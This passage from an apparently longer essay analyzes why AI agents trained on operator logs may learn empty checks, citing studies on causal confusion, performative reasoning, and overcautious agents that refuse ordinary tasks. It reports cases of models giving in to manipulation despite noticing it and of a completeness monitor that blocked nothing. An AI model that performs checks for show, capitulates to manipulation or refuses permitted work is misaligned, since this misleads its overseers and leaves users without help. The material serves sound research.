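The vertical bar means "given". The first term penalizes a model for assigning low probability to the check, and the second for assigning low probability to what the operator did afterward. Neither term directly penalizes a model for failing to read r, so reading r lowers the loss only as far as it helps the model predict a.

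Now suppose that the host name is wrong in 1% of the demonstrations, and that the operators always stop when it is wrong and always delete when it is right. A model that runs every check and acts on every result has a loss of zero. A model that runs every check but ignores the results can do no better than to give deletion a probability of 99% and stopping a probability of 1% in every episode. Its average loss is:

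−0.99 × log 0.99 − 0.01 × log 0.01 ≈ 0.056 nats

A model that gives the check a probability of only 1% loses about 4.6 nats per episode, roughly 80 times as much as a model that ignores every result. Ignoring every result adds no more loss than giving the check a probability of 94.6% when the operators always ran it.

The loss therefore says little about how well the check protects the database. A better measure is the check's responsiveness:

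responsiveness = P(stop given a fault) − P(stop given no fault)

The operators have a responsiveness of 1, while the model that ignores the results has a responsiveness of 0. Its chance of stopping is the same whatever the machine returns, so all its checks are empty. Yet it runs the same check as the operators every time, and if it always takes the likelier action, it also matches their next step in 99% of episodes.

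The cost of ignoring results depends heavily on how common faults are in the demonstrations.

| Demonstrations with a fault | Average cost of ignoring every result (nats per episode) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.056 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 |
| None | 0 |

In the last row, the attentive and inattentive models both have a loss of zero, so more data of the same kind will never favor one over the other. When 1% of episodes have a fault, training favors the attentive model. Over 10,000 demonstrations, the inattentive model's extra loss adds up to 560 nats, most of it from the 100 episodes with a fault, and a capable model may well learn the rule from those. But the 100 faults may include wrong host names, tables that people still use and empty backup files, so the model might see some kinds only two or three times. It can also lower its loss on a handful of episodes by memorizing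 them.

Careless operators weaken the lesson further. If they notice only half of the wrong names, reading the result is worth about 0.025 nats per episode instead of 0.056.

There is a general limit behind these numbers. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, derive it for robots that receive camera images and a written instruction. In the notation used here, it is:

cost of ignoring r ≤ H(r | x, c)

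H is the entropy, which measures how uncertain r remains once x and c are known. Here r has only two values, right and wrong. The machine nearly always returns the name in the request, so the entropy is low and the model gains little from reading the output.

Lian and colleagues trained a robot model on images alone, without instructions. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for a model that also received the instructions. On another benchmark, it did nearly as well as the full model when each scene went with a single task. When the same scene could call for several tasks, so that the images did not show which one was wanted, it succeeded in 9.8% of attempts and the full model in 97.4%.

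Those robots could not see the instruction, so the experiment does not show that a model will ignore an input it does receive. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that some models do. When the researchers gave blank instructions to a model trained with real ones, its success on one set of tasks hardly changed. When they told robots to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. On long tasks, the model tested with blank instructions did much worse without real ones, so it had learned to use instructions where it needed them. An instruction is different from the result of a check, but a model has the same incentive to ignore either.

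### Causal confusion

Researchers found related failures in simpler imitators before language-model agents became common. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking accurately from the light. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network trained without the dashboard in view drives better, despite having less information, because it has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

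To test this, de Haan and colleagues added a small number to the screen of several Atari games to show the player's previous action. In Pong, the network given this number predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it had not trained on, but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving study by other researchers, in which a network given the car's past positions predicted the driver better but had about twice as many collisions. A developer who chose the network that best predicted such recordings would have chosen the one that performed worse.

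The database logs could mislead a model in a similar way. In nearly all of them, the deletion follows a full set of checks, so a model could learn to delete whenever the checks' outputs are present, whatever they contain. In use, an agent that had learned this would trigger the deletion itself by running the checks. This goes beyond what de Haan and colleagues tested, since their imitators had no checks to run.

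Their remedy was to find out what causes the expert's actions, either by asking the expert about selected situations or by letting the network act and seeing how well it did. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds the search for the relevant inputs into a robot's training, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked. Gaze data show which cues a worker was watching, which is part of what Ombredane and Faverge wanted from the study of work. Such data would not have helped with the Helios pilots if they looked at the pressurization switch without noticing its position.

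### Copying the previous action

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, the misleading cue was usually the expert's last action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. A driver waiting at a red light brakes at every moment until the light turns green, and then accelerates. A network that repeats the last recorded action predicts every action correctly except the first acceleration, but on the road it would never leave the light.

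Wen and colleagues expected this "copycat" behavior when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the imitator can work out the previous action from what it sees. They trained imitators on six simulated control tasks, then measured how well a separate network could guess each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to guess than the expert's. The more predictable an imitator was relative to the expert, the worse it tended to perform. Some imitators controlling a simulated cheetah never started to run.

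An agent that deletes databases meets both conditions. Its earlier commands are in the transcript, and after three uneventful steps, continuing is nearly always right. But one result in a hundred, like the green light, calls for a different action.

Later work suggests that copying past actions is common but not inevitable. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found this copying in older robot models, while newer ones, which produce movements by gradually removing noise from random ones, made too little use of their past actions. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, showed that a long history doesn't have to hurt these newer models if they have enough data and a suitable architecture. They add that nobody has rigorously established how far causal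 confusion applies to the newer models.

Language models can copy too. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), models chose among ten buttons with different rewards after seeing a history in which one button appeared repeatedly. A model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. A model with 27 billion parameters did so only 14% of the time, though it settled too early on the best button it had tried so far.

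Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents in longer tasks had a similar habit of imitating their own earlier responses instead of adapting to new feedback. Across eight environments, the model Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points when given its whole history and 64.9 when given only the last six rounds. Periodically clearing most of the history raised the score to 68.9. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, scored only 1.4 points lower with the full history than with the last few rounds. Both studies used small models and suggest that the problem shrinks as models improve.

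### What the operator saw and the log did not

An imitator can also fail because the expert acted on something the imitator cannot see. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives the example of a model that learns highway driving from drone recordings. The drone captures the cars' speeds and positions, but not the tail light that the driver was watching on the car in front.

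They reduce the example to quantities that are either 0 or 1, with z for the traffic that the drone records and l for the tail light. The driver scores 1 for choosing the action that suits the combination of z and l, and 0 otherwise. A driver who sees both always scores 1. The recordings don't show the light, so the same traffic appears with each of the two actions half of the time. A model that copies these frequencies perfectly chooses at random and scores 0.5 on average. More recordings would not raise that average, because they would show the same even split.

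The paper also proves that imitation can succeed if the learner sees everything the expert acted on. Otherwise, the learner needs a set of visible facts that accounts for every link between the action and the outcome except the action's own effect. No such set exists in the highway example, because the hidden light affects both what the driver does and whether that action is right.

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, applied the theory to harder tasks. In one, a simulated ant-like robot crosses a maze but cannot sense which way it faces, and wind makes its compass unreliable. Methods that ignored hidden influences learned to follow the compass and almost never reached the goal. Two new methods that left out such misleading inputs averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate. Both need a diagram of what causes what, which is easier to draw for a simulated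 maze than for an operator's judgment.

Operators know many things that the log doesn't record. For example, an operator may stop because a colleague mentioned that the test machine now holds customer data. The log then shows correct outputs followed by an unexplained stop, and the model can only learn that operators sometimes stop for no apparent reason. If the company logged the commands but not their outputs, the model learns to act without the outputs and starts its first real job with no practice in reading them.

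### Choosing demonstrations that contain the approved steps

Developers rarely train on every log they have. Because raw logs contain abandoned jobs and mistakes, developers may keep only those in which the operator followed the whole procedure. This filtering can remove the episodes in which a check made a difference.

Suppose a company has 10,000 logs, and the host name was wrong in 100 of them. In 80 of those cases, the operators noticed the error and stopped after the first command. In the other 20, they missed it, ran the remaining commands and deleted the wrong database. A filter that requires all four commands discards the 80 logs in which the check worked and keeps the 20 in which it failed.

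After this filter, every wrong host name left in the data is followed by a deletion, so a model that stopped at wrong names would have a higher loss than one that ignored the host name. If the developer also removes the jobs that ended in damage, the 20 bad logs go too. The data then contains no faults, which is the case in the last row of the table. The Ontario hospital lost information in much the same way when it sent charts back until nurses had ticked every box.

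Agents are commonly trained on successes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to book flights only from successful bookings, so it never sees what happens when someone fills in a form incorrectly. They had agents try alternative actions at each step and learn from the results, such as the error message after an invalid date. This improved on pure imitation across eight environments. However, those environments tested whether agents could complete tasks, and the improvement may not extend to abandoning them.

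### What the model already knows

The calculations so far leave out what the model learned before the demonstrations. A language model has trained on manuals, accident reports and system administrators' arguments about deleted data, among many other texts. It can usually explain why somebody should confirm a host name and what to do if the name is wrong. On this view, the demonstrations only have to indicate that the job calls for a careful operator, and the model can infer the rest, including the purpose of the check, from what it already knows.

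When no demonstration contains a fault, the training objective penalizes neither ignoring the results of checks nor heeding them. If a model would have stopped at a wrong name before the training, the training does not directly push it to change that behavior.

Training on demonstrations without faults might still make a model less responsive to wrong host names, even if every operator in the data acted correctly. Suppose that before training, the model stops at 90% of wrong host names and, by mistake, at 1% of right ones. The demonstrations contain only right names, so training penalizes only the mistaken stops. It may remove most of them by making the model more likely to go ahead with the deletion regardless of the host name. Cutting the mistaken stops from 1% to 0.1% in this way divides the odds of stopping by about ten. If the odds for wrong names fall by the same factor, from 9 to 1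 down to about 0.9 to 1, the model stops at only 47% of them. Cutting the mistaken stops to 0.01% would leave it stopping at 8%. Responsiveness, the difference between the two stop rates, would fall from 0.89 to 0.47 and then to 0.08.

The model could also avoid the mistaken stops by reading the names more accurately, which would increase its responsiveness. Both changes reduce the loss equally, so only an experiment can show which one occurs.

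Work on robots shows that imitation can damage earlier knowledge, but that this damage is avoidable. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common design that joins a pretrained vision-and-language model to a new, untrained part that controls movement. Each recording contains many images and movements but only one instruction, so the new part learns to rely on the images, and training the two together can damage the pretrained model's knowledge of language. On a benchmark that moved objects around or named different ones, two well-known models of this general type failed every attempt. Xu and colleagues trained the movement part on images first and introduced the instructions later, which raised the average success rate to 27%. A language agent has no such untrained part, so its knowledge may be safer.

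A model may not act on what it knows. In the button game, Schmied and colleagues asked the models to reason in writing before each choice. The reasoning was correct 87% of the time. In 64% of those cases, however, the model chose the button with the best results so far instead of the one its reasoning supported. Further training with rewards for good outcomes narrowed this gap between reasoning and choice.

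The reply is probably right about faults that people often write about, such as running a command on the wrong machine. It is weaker for a fault that only insiders would recognize, such as one involving a table with a dull name that holds this week's orders. The model has little prior knowledge of such faults, so the demonstrations are its main chance to learn about them.

### Which human causes carry over

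Some of the reasons people make empty checks don't apply directly to a model. A model does not get tired or want to go home, and it runs the same calculation for its thousandth answer as for its first. Its work can still get worse during a long job, as happened with the agents Wan and colleagues studied, but the cause there is the growing transcript, and deleting part of the transcript helps immediately.

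Fear of blame does not carry over directly either, since an agent has no manager to avoid and no professional license to lose. But the Ontario nurses' charts have a "yes" for every debriefing, including the ones that never took place, so a model trained on them would learn to write "yes" without being under the pressure the nurses faced. The same applies to fatigue, since tired operators' logs include checks they ran without reading the results.

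The rarity of faults affects models as well as people, because a model gains little from reading results that are nearly always normal. People who seldom find anything search less thoroughly. A language model still processes all of a short output every time, but the output can have less effect on its next action.

*Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) measures a gap of this kind in robots. It estimates how strongly a robot's next movements would respond to a new instruction, with about 1 being a full response. For one widely used model, the estimate fell from 0.93 at the start of a task to 0.01 after 20 steps, while the network's attention weight on the words of the instruction stayed close to its initial level. This resembles the pilots' looking without seeing, and it means that a developer cannot establish that an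 agent uses a result by showing that the network attends to it.

People and models can also both neglect rare events, but for different reasons. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave people and models a repeated choice between a safe option worth nothing and a risky one that paid 1 point nine times in ten and otherwise lost 10. The risky option loses on average, yet people chose it 71% of the time and the models between 74% and 90%. After a big loss, the models avoided the risky option for one round and then mostly went back to it. People's caution changed over many rounds and was greatest well after the loss. A near miss might therefore make an agent careful for one step and a person careful for much longer. The experiment used two small models from 2024 and studied learning within a conversation, not during training.

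The pressure to look careful is the part of the human precedent that applies most directly to AI agents. A developer who scores transcripts by their visible steps rewards the appearance of care, as auditors do when they see only paperwork. This can happen when the developer selects demonstrations, or later, when people or another model grade the agent's own attempts. The nurses and construction workers had their own reasons to care whether somebody got hurt, and some looked for hazards without the form. This training gives an agent no comparable reason unless the developer also rewards the outcome, though the model may already have something like one from earlier training.

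### Five predictions

A developer can test these arguments by planting faults, such as a wrong host name, in some jobs and leaving others normal. The share of jobs in which the agent runs the check shows how well it has learned to copy the step. The developer can then compare what the agent does after the check in faulty and normal jobs to see whether the check affects its actions.

1. After training on demonstrations with few or no faults, an agent will run the checks almost every time, but its responsiveness will be well below that of the operators it copied. An agent that stopped at planted faults as reliably as it ran the checks would count against this, and in favor of the view that pretrained knowledge is enough.

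2. If the number of demonstrations stays the same but more of them show an operator stopping at a fault, responsiveness will rise while the rate of running checks barely moves. The improvement will be greatest for the kinds of fault that the demonstrations contain.

3. Training only on logs that contain every approved step will produce tidier transcripts but lower responsiveness than training on the full set from which those logs came. If the selected logs include faults that operators overlooked, the agent may end up less responsive than it was before the training.

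4. Responsiveness will be higher for faults that manuals and accident reports often describe than for those that only insiders would recognize. Even so, an agent will carry on past some faults that it identifies correctly when somebody shows it the same output and asks whether it is safe to continue.

5. An agent that begins each job with an empty transcript will be as responsive on its thousandth job as on its first. Within one long transcript, responsiveness will fall as uneventful checks accumulate, and clearing the transcript will restore it. If it stays level instead, copying of earlier actions is not an important cause of that agent's empty checks.

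## Experiments on models trained to show careful steps

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, came fairly close to directly testing the five predictions. They trained pairs of agents by imitation. One agent in each pair learned from a teacher that took precautions, and the other from a teacher that did the same tasks without precautions. They then compared how well each agent copied its teacher on new tasks.

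### Safe and unsafe teachers

Their theory concerns a simple mathematical system that drifts, and a controller that keeps steering it back, roughly as a thermostat does with a room. The task sets how heavily each kind of drift counts against the controller, and every task has a best steering rule. The unsafe teacher uses the rule that works best on average. The safe teacher uses the one that works best against the worst disturbance of a given size. Slutzky and colleagues asked how much the right rule changes when the task changes slightly, and measured this with the Lipschitz constant:

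Lipschitz constant = largest possible value of (change in the right rule) / (change in the task)

An agent that has mastered some tasks has to work out the rule for a new task from similar ones. This is easy if the constant is small, because similar tasks then have similar rules.

The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, the safe teacher's constant is at least some multiple of the unsafe teacher's. That multiple is very large for some systems, but where it is below one, the theorem does not guarantee that safety is harder to learn. The safe teacher's constant was consistently larger in simulations, even where the conditions did not hold. The proof assumes that the agent copies its teacher perfectly on the training tasks, so more practice on those tasks would not remove the difficulty.

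The database job suggests why this might apply more widely. Requests to delete two different test databases look almost the same, and the commands differ by a single word. But if one of the databases also feeds the billing system, a careful operator has to do several things differently when deleting it.

Slutzky and colleagues also ran experiments, because the theorem does not directly show that an agent will copy a safe teacher badly. In one, agents learned to fly a simulated drone to various destinations. On new destinations, the copying error was about six times as high with a teacher that avoided no-go zones as with one that ignored them, and about eight times as high with a teacher that could cope with gusts of wind. On familiar destinations, the error was very small with every teacher.

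In another experiment, a language model created and updated customer records through a web browser. The teacher was GPT-5.2, a large OpenAI model. The safe version of the teacher received written rules, such as to notify the user before saving personal data, and to warn the user immediately before entering a clearly fake email address or a phone number that did not have ten digits. The student, a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, never saw the rules and had to learn them from recordings of the teacher.

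The experiment used 30 types of task, such as creating an account with a name, a phone number and a state. The researchers trained the student on 24 of them, then tested it on new examples of those 24 and on the six it had not seen. They counted an error whenever the student's next action did not exactly match the teacher's.

| Teacher | Errors on familiar types of task | Errors on new types of task |
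|---|---|---|
| Safe | 16.5% ± 3.5 | 25.9% ± 4.1 |
| Unsafe | 15.8% ± 2.6 | 16.9% ± 2.1 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over eight repetitions. On familiar tasks, the difference between the students is well within the variation between repetitions. On new tasks, the nine-point gap is larger than the sum of the two standard deviations, so it meets the researchers' criterion for a significant difference.

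However, a student that copied its teacher less accurately was not necessarily doing empty checks. On this measure, a warning worded differently from the teacher's was an error, and so was a click on the wrong button. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions in its recordings and the unsafe teacher 2,349, so about 12% of the safe teacher's actions were extra, and presumably most of these were warnings. If the safe teacher's student made no more mistakes on the ordinary actions than the unsafe teacher's student did, it must have got about nine in ten of the extra ones wrong. It may instead have made other mistakes too, such as warning about a valid phone number. Responsiveness depends on how often the student warned about bad values and how often it warned about good ones, and the error rate does not show either.

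The recordings also contained far more faults than ordinary office work would. The researchers gave each value that could be invalid a 40% chance of being invalid, so a form with two such values had at least one invalid value 64% of the time. The experiment therefore does not test prediction 1, which is about demonstrations with few or no faults. It gives some support to the claim in prediction 2 that agents improve most on what the demonstrations contain, although the students had trouble with new types of task and not necessarily with new types of fault. The jobs took about ten actions each, too few to test prediction 5, that responsiveness falls over a long transcript.

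The student was also tiny by current standards. A larger model might recognize a fake email address on any form, and might do even better if it could read the rules, as the teacher did.

### Whether caution survives later training

Developers usually train a model in several stages, so caution learned in one stage has to last through the next. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected agents to lose it. Earlier studies had found that chat models became more willing to comply with harmful requests after further training, sometimes even when the new data was harmless. Plaut instead studied ordinary requests that an agent can carry out carelessly.

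The agents worked on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. In one task, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. A grading model scored each transcript from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Plaut tested 19 models that anyone can download, and none scored well on safety. They typically acted at the first opportunity without first getting the information they needed.

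Plaut then trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters using direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of transcripts to make the better one in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Unlike imitation learning, this method gives the model examples of what not to do. Plaut trained some copies of each model for safety alone, some for helpfulness alone, and some for one and then the other. Plaut reserved half of the tasks for testing and used a different model to grade the tests than to grade the training data.

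To find out how much of the safety training survived, Plaut calculated:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

In the experiment, an average of 84% of the effect of safety training persisted after helpfulness training. For example, if a model scores 2.5 after safety training only and 1.5 after helpfulness training only, 84% persistence means it scores 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Individual models ranged from 64% to 105%, and the figures above 100% are probably noise. When safety training came second, it erased nearly all of the gain in helpfulness.

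This result bears on the reasoning behind prediction 1, that a model might lose its caution when it trains on demonstrations in which going ahead is always right. Plaut's agents mostly kept their caution through training that rewarded getting the job done. But the second stage used pairs of transcripts from risky tasks, not recordings of uneventful ones. Plaut also could not rule out that the agents stayed cautious only because the helpfulness training was ineffective. The study covers one benchmark, one training method and four models that were well behind the best available.

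The safety scores do not show whether the agents became better at telling dangerous tasks from harmless ones. Most ToolEmu tasks involve some risk, and an agent that refuses outright typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. An agent that went from stopping in 20% of both dangerous and harmless tasks to stopping in 80% of both would get a much better safety score, but its responsiveness would still be zero.

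Plaut's other main finding is consistent with this kind of general reluctance. Across the trained models, the more safety improved, the more helpfulness fell, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. None of the models learned to be both safe and helpful, even though their training data included transcripts from models, such as GPT-5.1, that scored well on both.

Plaut reproduces two transcripts of the metformin task, both from the model Qwen 2.5 7B. Before the safety training, the agent tried to update the patient's record without reading it and got an error. It then listed the patient's documents to find the right one, saw earlier doses of 500 and 1,000 milligrams twice a day, and made up a new dose of 1,500. It scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness.

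After the safety training, the agent wrote a command to look up the patient's details and, in the same message, asked the user to confirm the new dose. It labeled the question as its final answer, which ended the job before the software could run the command. The agent scored 3 for safety, and asking was the safe thing to do. But the look-up was an empty check because it never returned a result. One transcript does not show how common such look-ups are.

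### Second thoughts that confirm the first answer

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and after reaching an answer they often write something like "wait" and go through the problem again to check their work. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what these checks achieve. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and had another language model mark every line that contained a possible final answer. They counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

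More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2% replaced a wrong answer with the right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the solutions, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Reflections that rarely correct an answer may still be real checks. If a model's first answers are usually right, even a perfect checker will confirm most of them, just as an attentive pilot will nearly always find the switch in the right place. A better measure is how often a model corrects a wrong answer. In two smaller models that Kang and colleagues trained, a wrong answer was followed by a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time.

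Even rare corrections can be valuable. When the researchers made the reasoning model Qwen3-8B stop as soon as it produced an answer, it wrote 30% less, but its share of wrong answers rose from 15.3% to 19.1%. The reflections that normally followed its first answer had apparently been preventing about one in five of the errors it would have made without them.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether a model becomes better at correcting itself if it trains on more reflection, the text in which a model checks an answer it has already given. They cut off long solutions after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and made six training sets with equal amounts of text. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these sets. The models trained on solutions with six answers were on average 4.05 percentage points more accurate than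 those trained on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and corrected mistakes for only 0.3, although the models wrote thousands of extra words of reflection per problem. The researchers suggest that seeing several ways to reach an answer helps a model solve new problems.

A further experiment tested prediction 2, that agents will respond to faults more often if more of their demonstrations show somebody doing so. It used five training sets built from the same 6,000 or so problems. The share of solutions that included a correction ranged from none to all, and in the remaining solutions every intermediate answer was right. The Llama model's chance of correcting a wrong answer was 5.0% when no training solutions included a correction and 5.3% when all of them did. For the Qwen model, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%. More examples of correction made no real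 difference, which counts against the prediction.

Prediction 2 might still hold for agents that use tools. A model that rereads its own algebra gets no new information and may repeat its mistake. A host name comes from outside the model and either matches the request or does not, so a model may learn to stop at a wrong name much more easily than it learns to find its own errors.

A model can also have the relevant knowledge and not use it. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models on writing trick questions of the kind psychologists use to see whether people think before they answer. The models were not allowed to copy questions from published tests. When a question failed, the same model explained what was wrong with it, wrote itself advice and tried again.

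The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%. But 85% of the failed revisions had the same kind of fault as the original question, compared with the 75% expected by chance. Trying again without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. One model, o4-mini, wrongly reasoned that a well-known riddle about lily pads was not in the published tests, and submitted the riddle both times.

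Weatherhead and colleagues say that models can list the published questions when asked. This fits part of prediction 4, that an agent will carry on past some faults it could identify if asked. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not train the models on demonstrations. They also used other language models as graders, and these agreed only moderately with human graders.

### Reasoning after the answer has settled

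Kang and colleagues analyzed what the models wrote. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) also examined the internal states of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, as the models answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through its reasoning. They compared the probe with two other methods: interrupting the model to make it answer immediately, and having a separate language model read the text so far and judge whether the reasoning had settled on an answer.

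On questions that mostly required recall, the probe predicted the final answer with high accuracy almost from the start, long before the separate model could predict it from the text. For example, when asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% before any of this text and stayed there throughout. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

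On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started close to chance. With DeepSeek-R1 they improved at almost the same rate, so the written reasoning kept pace with the internal answer. With GPT-OSS the rates matched less closely, but still more closely than on the easy questions. Smaller models also showed a smaller gap on easy questions, probably because they had to work out answers that the large models could recall.

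The study also found that visible changes of mind often reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to easy questions, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. The model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization in 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% of the steps in the rest. If it wrote "wait" merely out of habit, the two rates should have been the same. On one Python programming question, the model first leaned toward an answer that was right for an older version. It then noticed that the question specified Python 3 and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

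Boppana and colleagues overstate their result when they say in their abstract that changes of mind occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts. The rate in confident responses was nearly half the rate in those responses. The timing was also inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often soon after an internal shift as at other times on easy questions, but not on hard ones. With GPT-OSS, the visible change tended to come before the internal one. A transcript full of second thoughts is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure, but a particular "wait" does not show that it changed its mind at that point.

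In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At each step, they estimated whether the model had internally settled on the right answer and checked whether it had appeared in the text yet. The two agreed at 62% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal answer had stopped changing but the model kept writing.

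The researchers then replaced the text of such steps, and accuracy stayed essentially the same. This comes close to a direct demonstration that the checks were empty. However, the researchers had selected steps at which the internal answer barely changed, so the finding does not apply to the models' reasoning as a whole.

Both studies support the idea behind prediction 1 that a model can go through the steps of a check without using them. They do not show that this makes the model less reliable. A second look at an easy question may be as unnecessary as a backup of an empty database. The problem arises if the model also fails to use the check when its first answer is wrong.

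### When copying the form brings the substance

The best evidence that copied steps can be more than theater comes from *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, on about 4,600 long solutions to mathematics problems. A reasoning model had written these solutions, which included dead ends, revisions and checks. The researchers then damaged the solutions in various ways and trained a fresh copy of the model on each damaged set.

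| Solutions used for training | Average score on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions that all reached a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Correct solutions with 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Correct solutions without phrases such as "wait" | 63.0% |
| Correct solutions with all digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Correct solutions with the steps shuffled | 56.1% |
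| Correct solutions with the reasoning deleted, leaving only the final explanation | 49.5% |
| Correct solutions with the steps replaced by steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

Training on solutions that all reached the wrong answer produced about two-thirds of the improvement that training on correct ones did. Some of the wrong solutions may have been good except for a single slip, but that cannot explain why the model also improved when most of the digits were random and the arithmetic was often nonsense. The published version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, limits its conclusion about structure to training on small amounts of data like those used here.

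The model trained on shuffled solutions learned only the form of careful reasoning. More than 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It used more of these phrases than the model trained on intact solutions but scored no better than the original model. An auditor who judged the models by how often they appeared to check their work would have rated the worse model higher.

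Li and colleagues use "structure" to mean how the steps fit together. A check comes after the thing it checks, and the next step depends on the check's result. This dependence seldom shows in the database logs, whereas the mathematics solutions contained many dead ends where the writer had to turn back. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from demonstrations in which checks visibly affect what happens next. It gives less evidence about demonstrations in which every check passes.

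The experiment with deleted reasoning is consistent with prediction 3, that training only on logs with every approved step will produce tidier transcripts but lower responsiveness. When the researchers left only the clean final explanation of each correct answer in the training data, the model did worse than it had before training. However, the model also wrote shorter responses, which may account for some of the fall, and a low mathematics score is not the same as a failure to stop at a fault.

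The small amount of training needed also supports the main objection to prediction 1, that the model already knows how to be careful and the demonstrations only have to bring this out. A few thousand examples improved the model considerably, and in a related experiment the researchers got similar gains by training fewer than 5% as many parameters as the model contains.

Li and colleagues measured only the final score, which does not separate better first answers from better corrections. Kang and colleagues separated the two and found that nearly all of the benefit of reflective solutions came from better first answers. If the same is true of Li's model, copying somebody who checked their work made it better at solving problems but may not have made it better at noticing when it was wrong.

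## Agents in use: compliant records and careless actions

Much of the work that companies give to agents has no answer key, so companies often check the form of the output instead, using software that rejects a report if a required part is missing. *Evaluation Theater*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested one such safeguard and found that it made no difference.

### A completeness check that blocked nothing

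The test simulated a security operations team, which reviews signs of possible attacks on a company's computers. Eight leading language models gave verdicts and could later change them. Sometimes they changed a verdict for a legitimate reason, and sometimes because of manipulation (social engineering). Before accepting a verdict, a program checked whether the model's report had addressed all the evidence.

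The models changed their verdicts in 193 trials, 144 times legitimately and 49 times under manipulation. Every report got a perfect score for completeness, and the program blocked none of them, so its responsiveness was zero. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because even a program that caught only 6% of bad changes would miss all 49 just one time in twenty. The program checked whether the reports contained certain parts, and a model that has given in to manipulation can supply those parts as easily as one that has found a mistake.

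Some models wrote in their reports that they were suspicious, then changed the verdict anyway. The paper calls this "recognize-but-capitulate". It resembles the operation in Graz where somebody pointed out a mismatch in the surgical site and the team continued with the time-out. It also fits part of prediction 4, that an agent will continue despite some faults it can identify. The 193 trials include only those in which a verdict changed, so they do not show how often models resisted manipulation.

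As an alternative, the paper proposes a "Cognitive Compliance Index", which scores signals in the report's content that the completeness check ignores. Given one legitimate change and one manipulated change, the index ranks them correctly about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but this result comes from one simulation. If developers trained models to score well on the index, the models might learn to write reports with the right content and still give in.

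### Tasks solved by breaking the rules

Developers can check the result of an agent's work instead of relying on its report. In τ-bench, a widely used test, an agent serves airline or retail customers played by another language model. The agent has a written policy on matters such as refunds, and it usually passes if the company's database ends up in the right state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined how the agents reached that state.

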